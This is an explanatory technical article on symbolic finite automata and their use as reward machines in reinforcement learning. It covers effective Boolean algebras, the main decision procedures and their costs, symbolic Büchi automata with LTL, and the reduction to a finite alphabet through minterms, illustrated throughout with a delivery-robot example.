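# Symbolic automata over infinite observation alphabets: what predicate labels add and why they give no memory of values

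## What is an automaton's alphabet, and why is it a problem for agents?

A finite automaton is a mathematical model of a machine that has finitely many internal states and reads a sequence of inputs one at a time. Each input is called a letter, the set of all possible letters is the automaton's alphabet, and a finite sequence of letters is a word. Programmers use finite automata to search text and to check hardware designs. Researchers also use them to define an agent's task in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

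In the textbook definition, an automaton's alphabet is a finite list of letters. An agent with a position sensor and a scale reads real numbers, and no finite list contains them all. Symbolic automata remove this restriction by labeling transitions with conditions such as "position is at least 8" instead of listed letters, but they still have the classical automaton's very limited memory.

### Finite automata and their memory

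*Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (Rabin and Scott, 1959) gave the definition that textbooks still use with little change. It starts from "a finite alphabet given in advance", usually written Σ. An automaton over Σ has a finite set U of states, a starting state u₀, a set F of final states, and a table δ with one entry for every pair of a state and a letter. The entry δ(u, σ) is the state the automaton moves to when it reads the letter σ in state u.

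The automaton starts in u₀ and reads the word one letter at a time, using the current state and letter to look up the next state. The states it passes through form a run, so a word of n letters gives a run of n + 1 states. The automaton accepts the word if the last state of the run is final. The set of all words it accepts is its language, and a language is regular if some finite automaton accepts it. In their basic form, regular expressions, the search patterns used in text editors, describe the same class of languages.

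A two-state automaton is enough for an example. Its alphabet has three letters: c for "at the coffee machine", o for "at the office" and n for "at neither".

| State | reads c | reads o | reads n |
|---|---|---|---|
| *empty* (start) | *carrying* | *empty* | *empty* |
| *carrying* (final) | *carrying* | *carrying* | *carrying* |

On the word n c n n o, the run is *empty, empty, carrying, carrying, carrying, carrying*, so the automaton accepts the word. Its language consists of every word with at least one c.

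The automaton's only memory is its current state. It is in *carrying* after the word c, after n c n, and after a thousand c's in a row, so its later behaviour is the same in each case. Rabin and Scott compare the input to typing on a keyboard, where each key moves the machine to its next state and the machine needs no permanent record of the keystrokes.

More states let an automaton remember more, but always a finite amount. If c switched the automaton back and forth between its two states, the state would show whether the number of c's so far is odd. No finite automaton can keep track of the number itself. If an automaton with k states reads each of the words c, cc, ccc and so on, up to k + 1 letters, two of the words must end in the same state, because there are more words than states. The automaton then gives the same answer for both words whatever letters follow, so it can't tell the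 two numbers apart.

A theorem that Rabin and Scott credit to Nerode turns this argument into an exact test. Two words x and y are equivalent if, for every word z, xz and yz are either both in the language or both outside it. The language is regular exactly when this relation sorts all words into finitely many classes. Rabin and Scott also discuss automata that can move back and forth over their input. These accept no more languages than automata that read it once from left to right, so the limit comes from the finite number of states, and rereading the input does not remove it.

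### Rewards that depend on history

The usual model of an agent's environment is a Markov decision process. It has a set S of environment states, a set A of actions, probabilities p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r(s, a, s′) for each step. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. The Markov assumption is that the probabilities of the next state and the reward for the step do not depend on anything before the current state.

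This assumption often fails for rewards, as Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove pointed out in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996). People frequently want to reward a course of behaviour, and its last state may look like any other.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that moves on a grid of 12 by 9 cells and observes only its current cell. It earns 1 for going to the coffee machine and then to the office, and 0 otherwise. Suppose it starts at (4, 6), steps left to the coffee machine at (3, 6), steps back, and then goes down through (4, 5) to the office at (4, 4). It earns 1 on the last step. If it had gone straight down from (4, 6), it would have earned 0 for the same last step, from (4, 5) to (4, 4), so no reward function r(s, a, s′) can return the correct value in both cases.

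*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) repairs the model by changing only the definition of the reward function, which now takes the whole sequence of states so far as its argument. The policy then has to take the whole sequence too. Since the number of possible sequences grows with every step, an agent can no longer learn a table with one row per situation.

The alternative is to put the relevant part of the history into the state. Bacchus and colleagues note that this always works if the states hold enough information, but that such states are often difficult to design by hand. Their algorithm builds them automatically from formulas of a temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events.

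### Reward machines and the product

A reward machine does this job with a finite automaton. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea on a similar office grid. The designer chooses a finite set P of propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the agent is at the coffee machine". A letter is the set of propositions that hold at a step, and the set of all possible letters is the propositional alphabet, written 2^P. The office grid has eight propositions (coffee, mail, office, decoration and four marked places), which makes 2⁸ = 256 letters.

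To avoid writing out 256 columns, people label the transitions with formulas such as "coffee and no decoration". Each formula stands for a set of letters, in this case the 64 that contain coffee and lack decoration. The alphabet is still finite, so one could write out the full table.

On each letter, the machine moves to its next state and outputs a reward. In the general definition, the output is a reward function over s, a and s′. A *simple* reward machine outputs a number instead, and most worked examples use this kind. The coffee automaton becomes a simple reward machine if, in the state *carrying*, a letter that contains "office" outputs 1 and ends the task, and every other transition outputs 0.

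The labelling function L turns environment states into letters. In the 2018 definition, L maps each state to the set of propositions true there. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, let L depend on the whole step (s, a, s′). On the robot's detour past the coffee machine, L produces the labels {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}, and the reward machine gives a reward of 1 on the last label.

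The agent then learns in the product, a decision process whose states are pairs (s, u) of an environment state and a machine state. Its transition probabilities are

$$p'\big((s',u') \mid (s,u),a\big)=\begin{cases}p(s'\mid s,a) & \text{if } u'=\delta(u,L(s,a,s')),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The environment still moves by chance, and the machine state follows from the label. A step down gives a reward of 1 in the pair ((4, 5), *carrying*) and no reward in ((4, 5), *empty*), so the reward again depends only on the present state. The state space is larger, since 108 cells and two machine states make 216 pairs. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy for the product has the same expected return in the original problem. Standard algorithms therefore apply, and those that converge to an optimal policy still do. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza,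 Gavran and Neider, 2025) describes the machine's role as keeping just enough memory to make the reward Markovian again.

Giving the learning algorithm access to the machine also speeds up learning, because the algorithm can work out what reward each step would have earned in every other machine state. For example, a robot that enters the office without coffee also learns from that step how to reach the office with coffee.

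The machine's expressive power follows from that of finite automata. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that the reward can depend on the history only to the extent that finitely many regular expressions can distinguish histories. The machine therefore cannot express a reward for the number of visits to a cell when that number has no upper limit. They leave such tasks to agents with an external memory.

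### Observations that are numbers

All of this depends on L, which comes from outside the machine. Corazza and colleagues suggest thinking of labels as knowledge that the user provides. If the user has none, L can return the current step (s, a, s′) itself. Their environments have finitely many states, so the resulting alphabet is large but valid. With infinitely many states, the alphabet would be infinite, and the table δ would need infinitely many columns.

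*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) defines a discrete and a continuous version of the office grid. In the discrete version, x is a whole number from 0 to 14 and y is a whole number from 0 to 10. A two-state automaton that read these positions directly would need a table of 2 × 165 = 330 entries, which would be tedious to write but possible. In the continuous version, x and y are real numbers with 0 ≤ x < 15 and 0 ≤ y < 11, so there are infinitely many positions and no finite table can list them.

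Continuous observations are common in reinforcement learning. In Gymnasium, a widely used library of environments (*Gymnasium*, 2024), every environment declares an observation space, which specifies the structure of the agent's observations. *Behavior Cloning in OpenAI using Case Based Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of Lunar Lander, from the older library Gym, where an observation contains a spacecraft's position, angle and velocity. The declared range of a feature in Gym may run from −1 to +1 or be unbounded.

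Computers store numbers in finitely many bits, so every alphabet is finite in practice, but it can still be too large for a transition table. A pair of 64-bit readings has 2¹²⁸ possible values. Nobody can store a table with a column for each value, and an agent would encounter almost none of them in any feasible amount of training.

In practice, people write a labelling function that reduces the numbers to a few propositions. Alechina and Logan, in *Lecture 2*, a set of teaching slides on reward machines, suggest that the labels might be a relevant subset of the effects of the agent's actions. Someone still has to choose the subset and write the code that detects it. Krug and Neider object that this takes manual work for every environment and task, and that the function must be general enough to serve many tasks yet specific enough for the one at hand. The function is also an extra component,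 because a standard environment returns an observation and a reward but no labels.

Krug and Neider also claim that reward machines cannot represent even Markovian tasks without suitable labels. Toro Icarte and colleagues state that a reward machine with a single state can express any Markovian reward. The two claims are compatible because they concern different kinds of reward machine. A general reward machine outputs a reward function that takes the environment state as an argument, so it can bypass the labels. Krug and Neider consider simple reward machines, whose output depends only on the machine state and the label. Such a machine can reward reaching a particular spot only if some label singles out that spot.

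Recent work relaxes the assumption that the labelling function is perfect and known. Parac and colleagues allow it to make mistakes, as real sensors do. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) infers both the reward machine and the labelling function from sequences of states, though for environments with finitely many states. Both approaches still place a layer of propositions between the environment and the automaton.

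### A delivery robot

A robot carries goods along a corridor 10 metres long. At each step it observes a pair of real numbers (x, w), where x is its position in metres, from 0 to 10, and w is the weight it carries in kilograms. The loading bay is the stretch with x ≥ 8, and the base is the stretch with x ≤ 2. Each observation is a letter, and a trip is a word (x₁, w₁), (x₂, w₂), …, (xₙ, wₙ).

**Task A.** The robot reaches the bay and later the base, and w ≤ 20 at every step.

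**Task B.** The weight that the robot reads on reaching the base equals the weight it read on reaching the bay. To be exact, let i be the first step with x ≥ 8 and j the first step after i with x ≤ 2. The task requires both steps to exist and w_j = w_i. (A real scale would call for some tolerance.)

**Task C.** The weight never rises from one step to the next: w_{k+1} ≤ w_k for every k from 1 to n − 1.

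The tasks are independent of one another, as a few short trips show.

| Trip, as pairs (x, w) | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (5, 0), (9, 12), (6, 12), (1, 12) | yes | yes | no |
| (9, 12), (5, 11), (1, 10) | yes | no | yes |
| (9, 25), (5, 25), (2, 25) | no | yes | yes |

Task A compares each reading with a constant (8, 2 or 20) that the designer knows before the robot sets off. The weight conditions in Tasks B and C compare one reading with another, and the designer knows neither value in advance.

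## How does a symbolic automaton read infinitely many possible inputs?

A symbolic finite automaton (SFA) has finitely many states and transitions, but each transition carries a guard, a predicate that is true or false of each letter. One guard, such as x ≥ 8, can cover infinitely many letters. A program that analyses such an automaton only needs to check whether any letter satisfies a given combination of guards, so it never lists the letters.

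### Effective Boolean algebras

The guards come from an effective Boolean algebra. D'Antoni and Veanes, in *The power of symbolic automata and transducers*, define it as a tuple

$$\mathcal{A} = (D, \Psi, [\![\cdot]\!], \bot, \top, \vee, \wedge, \neg).$$

- D is the domain, the set of all letters. It may be infinite.
- Ψ is the set of predicates.
- ⟦·⟧ maps each predicate to the set of letters that satisfy it.
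- ⊥ is a predicate that no letter satisfies, and ⊤ is one that every letter satisfies.
- The connectives ∨, ∧ and ¬ turn predicates into new predicates in Ψ, and they must agree with the operations on sets: ⟦φ ∧ ψ⟧ is the intersection of ⟦φ⟧ and ⟦ψ⟧, ⟦φ ∨ ψ⟧ is their union, and ⟦¬φ⟧ is the rest of D.

"Effective" means that there must be a procedure that decides, for every predicate φ, whether at least one letter satisfies it. D'Antoni and Veanes note that, in practice, an algebra is a programming interface with one method for each operation. The automata algorithms call those methods and do not depend on how the predicates are represented.

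For the robot, let D be the set of pairs (x, w) with 0 ≤ x ≤ 10 and w ≥ 0. The predicate x ≥ 8 ∧ w ≤ 20 is satisfiable, for example by (9, 12). The predicates x ≥ 8 ∧ x ≤ 2 and x > 10 are both unsatisfiable, although x > 10 would be satisfiable if D contained all pairs of real numbers.

Three algebras show how much the choice of predicates matters.

| Algebra | A letter | Example of a guard | How to decide satisfiability |
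|---|---|---|---|
| Character intervals | a character code | code in [48, 58), the digits 0 to 9 | compare the ends of intervals |
| Linear arithmetic | a number or tuple of numbers | x ≥ 8 ∧ 2x + w ≤ 30 | call an SMT solver |
| Propositional formulas | a set of true labels | coffee ∧ ¬decoration | call a SAT solver |

Intervals suit text search, where symbolic automata began. D'Antoni and Veanes say that practical regular expressions use an alphabet of 2¹⁶ characters, because of the UTF-16 encoding, and that classical automata could not handle alphabets of that size efficiently. *On the Complexity of Symbolic Finite-State Automata* (Fisman, Frenkel and Zilles, 2021) defines an interval algebra whose basic predicates have the form [a, b), which includes a and excludes b. The intersection of [a, b) and [c, d) is [max(a, c), min(b, d)), and it contains a letter exactly when its left end is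 smaller than its right end. The negation of an interval is at most two intervals. Fisman and colleagues use these two facts to show that a program can check any formula over intervals in time linear in the formula's length. The result also holds for intervals of real numbers.

Linear arithmetic can express more than separate intervals on x and w. For example, the guard 2x + w ≤ 30 relates these two components of the same letter. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers or other data types is satisfiable, checks whether some letter satisfies the guard and can return one that does. This is harder to decide than with intervals, since the formulas may combine inequalities with "and", "or" and "not" in any way.

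The propositional algebra has a finite domain, the 2ᵏ ways of making k propositions true or false. Ordinary reward machines label their transitions with formulas from this algebra, so they already use a small part of the theory of symbolic automata. A SAT solver checks whether a formula can be true.

### The definition and the automaton for Task A

An SFA is a tuple M = (𝒜, U, u₀, F, Δ), where 𝒜 is an effective Boolean algebra. As in a classical automaton, U is the set of states, u₀ is the starting state and F is the set of final states. Δ replaces the table δ with a finite set of transitions (u, φ, u′), each of which allows the automaton to move from u to u′ when it reads a letter in ⟦φ⟧. The automaton accepts the word a₁a₂…aₙ if there is a run u₀, u₁, …, uₙ that ends in a final state and, for every step i, Δ contains a transition (uᵢ₋₁, φ, uᵢ) with aᵢ ∈ ⟦φ⟧.

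Task A requires the robot to reach the bay and later the base, with w ≤ 20 at every step. A symbolic automaton with four states and nine transitions is enough to represent this task.

| State | Guard | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| *to bay* (start) | x < 8 ∧ w ≤ 20 | *to bay* |
| | x ≥ 8 ∧ w ≤ 20 | *to base* |
| | w > 20 | *failed* |
| *to base* | x > 2 ∧ w ≤ 20 | *to base* |
| | x ≤ 2 ∧ w ≤ 20 | *done* |
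| | w > 20 | *failed* |
| *done* (final) | w ≤ 20 | *done* |
| | w > 20 | *failed* |
| *failed* | ⊤ | *failed* |

The state *done* needs its own check on the weight because the limit applies to the whole trip, including any steps after the robot returns. No transition leads from *failed* to any other state.

On the trip (1, 0), (5, 0), (9, 12), (6, 12), (1, 12), the run is *to bay, to bay, to bay, to base, to base, done*, so the automaton accepts. A second trip goes wrong halfway:

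| Letter | Guard it satisfies | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | x < 8 ∧ w ≤ 20 | *to bay* |
| (9, 18) | x ≥ 8 ∧ w ≤ 20 | *to base* |
| (5, 21) | w > 20 | *failed* |
| (1, 18) | ⊤ | *failed* |

The last letter shows the robot at the base with a permitted load, but the automaton is already in *failed* and rejects the word.

Running the automaton needs no solver. A program substitutes the two numbers into the guards of the current state and checks which guard is true. The satisfiability procedure is for questions about the whole automaton, whose answers must cover every possible letter.

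### Checking that the guards fit together

The guards of an SFA can overlap or leave gaps, which cannot happen in a transition table with one entry per letter. If the designer writes x ≤ 8 where the table above has x < 8, the letter (8, 0) satisfies two guards of *to bay*, and the automaton may either stay or move on. If the designer instead writes x < 8 and x > 8, no guard covers (8, 0) and the run stops.

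To test for overlaps, a program takes every pair of transitions (u, φ, u₁) and (u, ψ, u₂) that go from the same state to different states, and calls the satisfiability procedure on φ ∧ ψ. If every such conjunction is unsatisfiable, the automaton is deterministic, meaning each word has at most one run. The Task A automaton has three pairs to check in *to bay*, three in *to base* and one in *done*, so seven calls are enough even though the alphabet is infinite. Fisman and colleagues use a slightly stricter definition that also forbids overlapping guards on two transitions to the same state, but this does not change which words an automaton accepts.

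To test for gaps, the program takes the disjunction of all guards leaving a state and calls the procedure on its negation. Any letter that satisfies the negation is one the automaton cannot read in that state. If no state has such a letter, the automaton is complete. With an SMT solver, both tests also return an offending letter, such as (8, 0), so the designer can see what to repair.

### Emptiness and intersection

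The emptiness problem is to decide whether the automaton accepts any word at all. The algorithm has two stages:

1. Call the satisfiability procedure on every guard and delete the transitions whose guards are unsatisfiable.
2. Search the remaining graph for a path from the starting state to a final state.

Every such path gives at least one accepted word, because each guard along the path has a satisfying letter and the choice of one letter does not restrict the others. In the Task A automaton, the path *to bay, to base, done* gives the word (8, 0), (0, 0). The automaton does not model how the robot moves, so this word counts when checking for emptiness even though a real robot could hardly cover 8 metres in one step.

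Intersection combines two requirements into one automaton. Its states are pairs (p, q) of a state from each original automaton, and its starting state is the pair of starting states. Transitions (p, φ, p′) and (q, ψ, q′) give a transition from (p, q) to (p′, q′) with the guard φ ∧ ψ, provided that the satisfiability procedure finds a letter that satisfies this guard. A pair is final if both of its states are final.

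Suppose a second designer wants the robot never to visit the bay with a load under 25 kg. An automaton with one state and one looping transition expresses this, with the guard x < 8 ∨ w ≥ 25. In the intersection with Task A, the move from *to bay* to *to base* gets the guard

$$x \ge 8 \;\wedge\; w \le 20 \;\wedge\; (x < 8 \vee w \ge 25).$$

No letter satisfies it, so the algorithm drops the transition. Then no path leads to *done*, so the intersection is empty. The two requirements contradict each other, and the designers can learn this before anyone trains an agent on them.

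### Determinisation and complement

Nondeterministic SFAs, in which a word may have several runs, accept no more languages than deterministic ones. The proof adapts the classical subset construction, which follows all possible runs at once by using sets of states as the new states. With a finite alphabet, the construction goes through the letters one by one. With guards, it goes through combinations of guards:

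1. Start with the set {u₀}.
2. For a set P of states, collect the guards on all transitions that leave a member of P.
3. For each way of taking these guards as true or false, form the conjunction and call the satisfiability procedure. (A satisfiable conjunction of this kind is a minterm of the guards.)
4. If a letter exists, add a transition with that conjunction as its guard. It leads to the set of all states that the true guards point to.
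5. Repeat for every new set. A set is final if it contains a final state.

For example, suppose a state has a transition to p with the guard x ≥ 8 and a transition to q with the guard w ≤ 20. All four combinations of the guards holding or failing are satisfiable: the letter (9, 12) leads to {p, q}, (9, 25) to {p}, (5, 12) to {q}, and (5, 25) to the empty set. If the guard on the transition to q is x ≤ 2 instead, no letter satisfies both guards, so three transitions remain.

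Determinising an automaton with n states and k different guards may produce up to 2ⁿ states and 2ᵏ guards. D'Antoni and Veanes describe this as a predicate explosion on top of the familiar state explosion.

The complement of an automaton accepts exactly the words that the original rejects. The construction starts from a deterministic automaton and makes it complete. It adds a non-final state with a loop guarded by ⊤. For each state whose outgoing guards don't cover every input, it adds a transition to this new state, guarded by the negation of the disjunction of those guards. Then it swaps final and non-final states. The construction requires determinism because a nondeterministic automaton may have both an accepting and a rejecting run on the same word, and would still accept that word after the swap.

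Completion would also have produced the state *failed* in Task A. If the designer leaves out *failed* and its transitions, the guards on the remaining transitions from *to bay* cover exactly the letters with w ≤ 20. The negation of their disjunction is equivalent to w > 20, the guard in the table.

### Equivalence and minimisation

Two automata are equivalent if they accept the same words. To test this, a program intersects each automaton with the complement of the other and checks whether both results are empty. If either is not, the path found during the check gives a word that only one of the two original automata accepts.

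In one variant of the Task A automaton, *done* has a single loop guarded by ⊤. The intersection of the variant with the complement of the original is not empty, because the word (8, 0), (0, 0), (0, 21) reaches *done* in the variant and *failed* in the original. The intersection of the original with the complement of the variant is empty. The variant is therefore strictly more lenient. It accepts the word above because it ignores the weight after the robot's return.

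Minimisation finds an equivalent deterministic automaton with as few states as possible. Given a complete automaton, a symbolic version of Moore's algorithm first marks every pair of a final and a non-final state as different. It then marks any pair (p, q) that has transitions (p, φ, p′) and (q, ψ, q′) where (p′, q′) is already marked and φ ∧ ψ is satisfiable. It repeats this step until it can mark no more pairs, then merges the states in each unmarked pair. In Task A, every pair ends up marked, so four states is the minimum for a complete automaton. If the designer had used separate failure states for the way out and the way back, the algorithm would have merged them.

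For classical automata with k letters and n states, Hopcroft's algorithm is faster than Moore's, taking O(kn log n) steps rather than O(kn²). The comparison is less clear for SFAs, because Hopcroft's algorithm makes fewer satisfiability checks but on guards that may be n times as long. Let t be the total number of transitions, ℓ the size of the largest guard and f(ℓ) the time needed to check a guard of that size. D'Antoni and Veanes give O(tn · f(ℓ)) for Moore's algorithm and O(t log n · f(nℓ)) for Hopcroft's. They report that Hopcroft's still does better in practice because solvers have become so good.

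### What the operations cost

The number of states is a poor measure of an SFA's size. One can shift complexity between the guards and the transitions, for instance by splitting φ₁ ∨ φ₂ ∨ φ₃ into three transitions. Fisman and colleagues therefore use three numbers: the number of states n, the largest number of transitions leaving a state m, and the size of the largest guard l, which counts its basic predicates and connectives. The Task A automaton has n = 4, m = 3 and l = 3. They give these bounds for the results of the main operations:

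| Operation | States | Outgoing transitions | Largest guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | n₁n₂ | m₁m₂ | conjunction of two guards |
| Complement (of a deterministic SFA) | n + 1 | m + 1 | disjunction of m guards |
| Determinisation | 2ⁿ | 2ᵐ | conjunction of nm guards |
| Minimisation | n | m | conjunction of m guards |

The bound 2ᵐ for determinisation looks too low. Suppose no state has more than two outgoing transitions, and a word of two letters can lead to any of four states. Suppose also that each of these four has one outgoing transition, to its own target, and that the four guards are independent. The set of these four states then needs 2⁴ = 16 outgoing transitions in the deterministic automaton, but the table allows only 2² = 4. The bound of D'Antoni and Veanes, which counts all different guards in the automaton, avoids this problem.

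Checking emptiness takes time proportional to n · m · sat(l), where sat(l) is the time one satisfiability check takes. Checking whether one automaton accepts every word that another accepts takes n₁n₂ · m₁m₂ satisfiability checks, each on a conjunction of two guards. The time per check depends on the algebra, so the algebra also affects whether either procedure is fast overall.

For intervals, checks take linear time, and the intersection of two deterministic automata has at most 2(m₁ + m₂) outgoing transitions per state. For m₁ = m₂ = 10, this is 40 instead of 100. For other algebras, Fisman and colleagues recommend "neat" automata, whose guards are conjunctions of basic predicates. Such guards are usually easy to check, because it is enough to look for two basic predicates that contradict each other. The Task A automaton is already neat if single comparisons count as basic. Rewriting an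 arbitrary automaton in this form may increase m to m · 2ˡ.

Raya (2023), in *The Complexity of Satisfiability Checking for Symbolic Finite Automata*, analyzes the emptiness problem, which is to decide whether an automaton accepts any word. He splits it into a question about the letters and a question about the order in which the automaton can use its transitions. If a program can decide the theory of the letters in polynomial time, the emptiness problem is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can verify in polynomial time. If the theory of the letters is in some class that contains NP, the emptiness problem is in the same class.

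The NP bound is consistent with the formula n · m · sat(l), because sat(l) covers a whole guard, including all its "and"s and "or"s. The formula is polynomial whenever sat(l) is, but sat(l) can itself be hard. Raya's procedure guesses which basic predicates are true, then checks only conjunctions of basic predicates and their negations against the theory. For linear inequalities over the real numbers, such conjunctions can be solved in polynomial time, while arbitrary combinations are as hard as any problem in NP. This hardness carries over to automata because a single transition can have a hard guard.

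Raya also lets the automaton impose linear constraints on how many letters satisfy each predicate, such as requiring the robot to spend as many steps in the bay as at the base. Finite automata alone cannot express this because the counts have no upper limit. The complexity bounds remain the same.

### When satisfiability is undecidable

All of these results assume that the satisfiability procedure exists, but for some natural predicates it does not. One example is an alphabet whose letters are tuples of twenty integers, with guards that include polynomial equations such as a³ + b³ = c² + 7. Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in integers.

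If satisfiability of guards is undecidable, so is emptiness of symbolic automata. Suppose an automaton has two states and a single transition, with guard φ, from the starting state to the final state. It accepts some word exactly when φ is satisfiable, so a program that decided emptiness for all such automata would also decide satisfiability. Equivalence is undecidable too, because one can compare this automaton with one that accepts nothing. Determinism and completeness are also undecidable. Transitions guarded by φ and ⊤ from one state to two different states overlap exactly when φ is satisfiable. If a state's only outgoing guard is ¬φ, some input has no transition from that state exactly when φ is satisfiable.

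We can still run the automaton, because checking a guard on a given letter only requires substituting twenty integers into an equation. The constructions for intersection, determinisation and complement also still work if they keep every transition without checking whether its guard is satisfiable. A transition with an unsatisfiable guard never applies to any letter, so keeping it makes the automaton bigger without changing its language. Repeated operations multiply these transitions.

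The problem is milder when a solver stops without deciding whether a guard is satisfiable. If the program keeps the transition, a result of "empty" is still correct because the program has deleted only transitions that no letter can take, but a result of "not empty" may be wrong because it may depend on a path that no word can follow.

### Words that never end

A delivery robot may run forever, so an automaton that checks whether it keeps making deliveries can't base acceptance on the last state of a run. Büchi automata, the standard model for infinite words, instead accept if some run visits final states infinitely often. *Symbolic Automata* (Veanes, Ball and colleagues, 2025) extends this model to guards from any effective Boolean algebra.

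Suppose the robot must visit both the bay and the base again and again, with w ≤ 20 at every step. A symbolic automaton with three states can check this.

| State | Guard | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| *round complete* (start, final) | x ≥ 8 ∧ w ≤ 20 | *to base* |
| | x < 8 ∧ w ≤ 20 | *to bay* |
| *to bay* | x ≥ 8 ∧ w ≤ 20 | *to base* |
| | x < 8 ∧ w ≤ 20 | *to bay* |
| *to base* | x ≤ 2 ∧ w ≤ 20 | *round complete* |
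| | x > 2 ∧ w ≤ 20 | *to base* |

If the robot repeats (9, 12), (5, 12), (1, 0), (5, 0) forever, the run returns to *round complete* every four letters, and the automaton accepts. If the robot makes one delivery and then parks at x = 5, the run stays in *to bay* and the automaton rejects. No finite part of the parked robot's record proves the failure, because the robot could always start moving again. A finite record can prove an overload, because a single letter with w > 20 ends the run for good.

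Engineers usually write such requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), in which G means "at every step from now on" and F means "at this step or some later one". The robot's requirement is

$$G(w \le 20) \wedge G\,F(x \ge 8) \wedge G\,F(x \le 2).$$

Veanes and colleagues replace the propositions of classical LTL with predicates from the algebra and translate the resulting formulas into automata. The preprint of this work (Veanes, Ball and colleagues, 2023) gives an example over the integers: x is always positive, and x stays even until it is divisible by 3. The translation turns this formula into nested tests on the next letter, x. If x is not positive, the formula fails. Otherwise, if x is divisible by 3, only "always positive" remains to be checked. If x is even but not divisible by 3, as 8 is, the whole formula still applies to the rest of the word. If x is neither even nor divisible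 by 3, the formula fails. To negate a formula, the method keeps the tests and negates their outcomes, so this step avoids determinisation.

The satisfiability procedure removes tests that cannot succeed, and which tests those are depends on the domain. One example requires x to stay positive up to and including the first step at which x < 1. Over the integers, no x satisfies both 0 < x and x < 1, so the requirement never ends and reduces to "x is always positive". Over the real numbers, the word 1, ½, 0, 0, 0, … satisfies the original requirement, because ½ passes both tests and x may take any value afterwards. Veanes and colleagues note that their main construction is correct even if these tests are not removed, but they consider removing them essential for any practical implementation.

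The translation first produces an alternating automaton, in which several states may all have to accept the rest of the word. A second algorithm converts this into an ordinary nondeterministic automaton, building states only as it reaches them. In the worst case, the number of states grows at least as fast as 3ⁿ under any such conversion. After the program removes the unsatisfiable transitions, it can check emptiness in linear time by searching for a final state that is reachable from the start and lies on a cycle.

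These steps allow model checking, the automatic verification of a system against a specification, for systems whose inputs are numbers. A program builds one automaton for the system and another for the negation of the specification, then checks whether their intersection is empty. If it is, every infinite behaviour of the modelled system meets the specification. If not, the cycle gives a concrete counterexample, which is an opening sequence of letters followed by a loop that repeats forever.

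LTL cannot express some regular properties, such as "the weight is at most 10 at every second step, with any weight in between". Veanes and colleagues add regular expressions, including their complements, to the logic and prove that the extended logic expresses exactly the languages of symbolic Büchi automata. For the published version, they also formalised the semantics of this logic in the proof assistant Lean and verified the theorem behind the letter-by-letter translation.

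The guards still apply to one letter at a time, in both the system's automaton and the requirement's. Such a model can't express that the robot moves at most 1 metre per step, because that compares two positions. Di Stefano (2025) notes in *Symbolic ω-automata with obligations* that extensions of infinite-word automata to infinite alphabets typically combine guards with registers, which are memory cells that preserve earlier information. Storing values can remove the guarantee of an answer. For example, the satisfiability algorithm in *Temporal Stream Logic modulo Theories*, which handles formulas that can also update values, does not always terminate.

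## What do predicate labels fix that a propositional alphabet does not?

A symbolic automaton has finitely many guards, so it can make only finitely many distinctions between letters. The Task A automaton reads pairs of real numbers, but it would work just as well with an alphabet of four labels. Predicates therefore add no expressive power beyond what a good labelling function could supply. Their advantage is practical, because the automaton contains the definitions of its labels in a form that a solver can analyse. Much of this advantage disappears when the observations are camera images, because nobody can write "holding the box" as a formula over pixels.

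### Minterms

Every guard in the Task A automaton is built from three comparisons, x ≥ 8, x ≤ 2 and w ≤ 20. For instance, x < 8 ∧ w ≤ 20 is ¬(x ≥ 8) ∧ w ≤ 20. Each comparison is true or false for a given letter, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations. Two of them require both x ≥ 8 and x ≤ 2, so no letter satisfies them. The other six are the minterms of the three comparisons, and they divide the alphabet into six cells.

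| x ≥ 8 | x ≤ 2 | w ≤ 20 | Letters in the cell | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true | in the bay, permitted load | (9, 12) |
| true | false | false | in the bay, overloaded | (9, 25) |
| false | true | true | at the base, permitted load | (1, 12) |
| false | true | false | at the base, overloaded | (1, 25) |
| false | false | true | in between, permitted load | (5, 12) |
| false | false | false | in between, overloaded | (5, 25) |

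Each letter belongs to exactly one cell, because it gives each comparison exactly one truth value.

The number of cells depends on the starting predicates. The automaton has seven different guards, and taking each whole guard as true or false gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations, of which only four are satisfiable. No guard depends on the position of an overloaded robot, so the three overloaded cells merge into one.

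### The reduction to a finite alphabet

With these four cells as letters, the Task A automaton becomes an ordinary transition table.

| State | bay, permitted | between, permitted | base, permitted | overloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *to bay* (start) | *to base* | *to bay* | *to bay* | *failed* |
| *to base* | *to base* | *to base* | *done* | *failed* |
| *done* (final) | *done* | *done* | *done* | *failed* |
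| *failed* | *failed* | *failed* | *failed* | *failed* |

To run this table on a trip, a program first replaces each observation with its cell. The trip (1, 0), (9, 18), (5, 21), (1, 18) becomes "base, bay, overloaded, base", and the run ends in *failed*, as it did with the guards.

The same construction works for any SFA M. Let μ₁, …, μ_N be the minterms of its guards, and let h(a) be the index of the minterm that the letter a satisfies.

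1. Each guard contains a cell completely or misses it completely. Two letters in the same cell satisfy exactly the same guards, by the definition of a minterm.
2. Replace each transition (u, φ, u′) with one transition (u, i, u′) for every cell i that φ contains. The result is a classical automaton over the finite alphabet {1, …, N}. Call its language R.
3. M can move from u to u′ on the letter a exactly when the new automaton can move from u to u′ on h(a). The two automata therefore have the same runs, one on a₁a₂…aₙ and the other on h(a₁)h(a₂)…h(aₙ).

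It follows that

$$L(M) = \{\,a_1a_2\ldots a_n : h(a_1)h(a_2)\ldots h(a_n) \in R\,\}.$$

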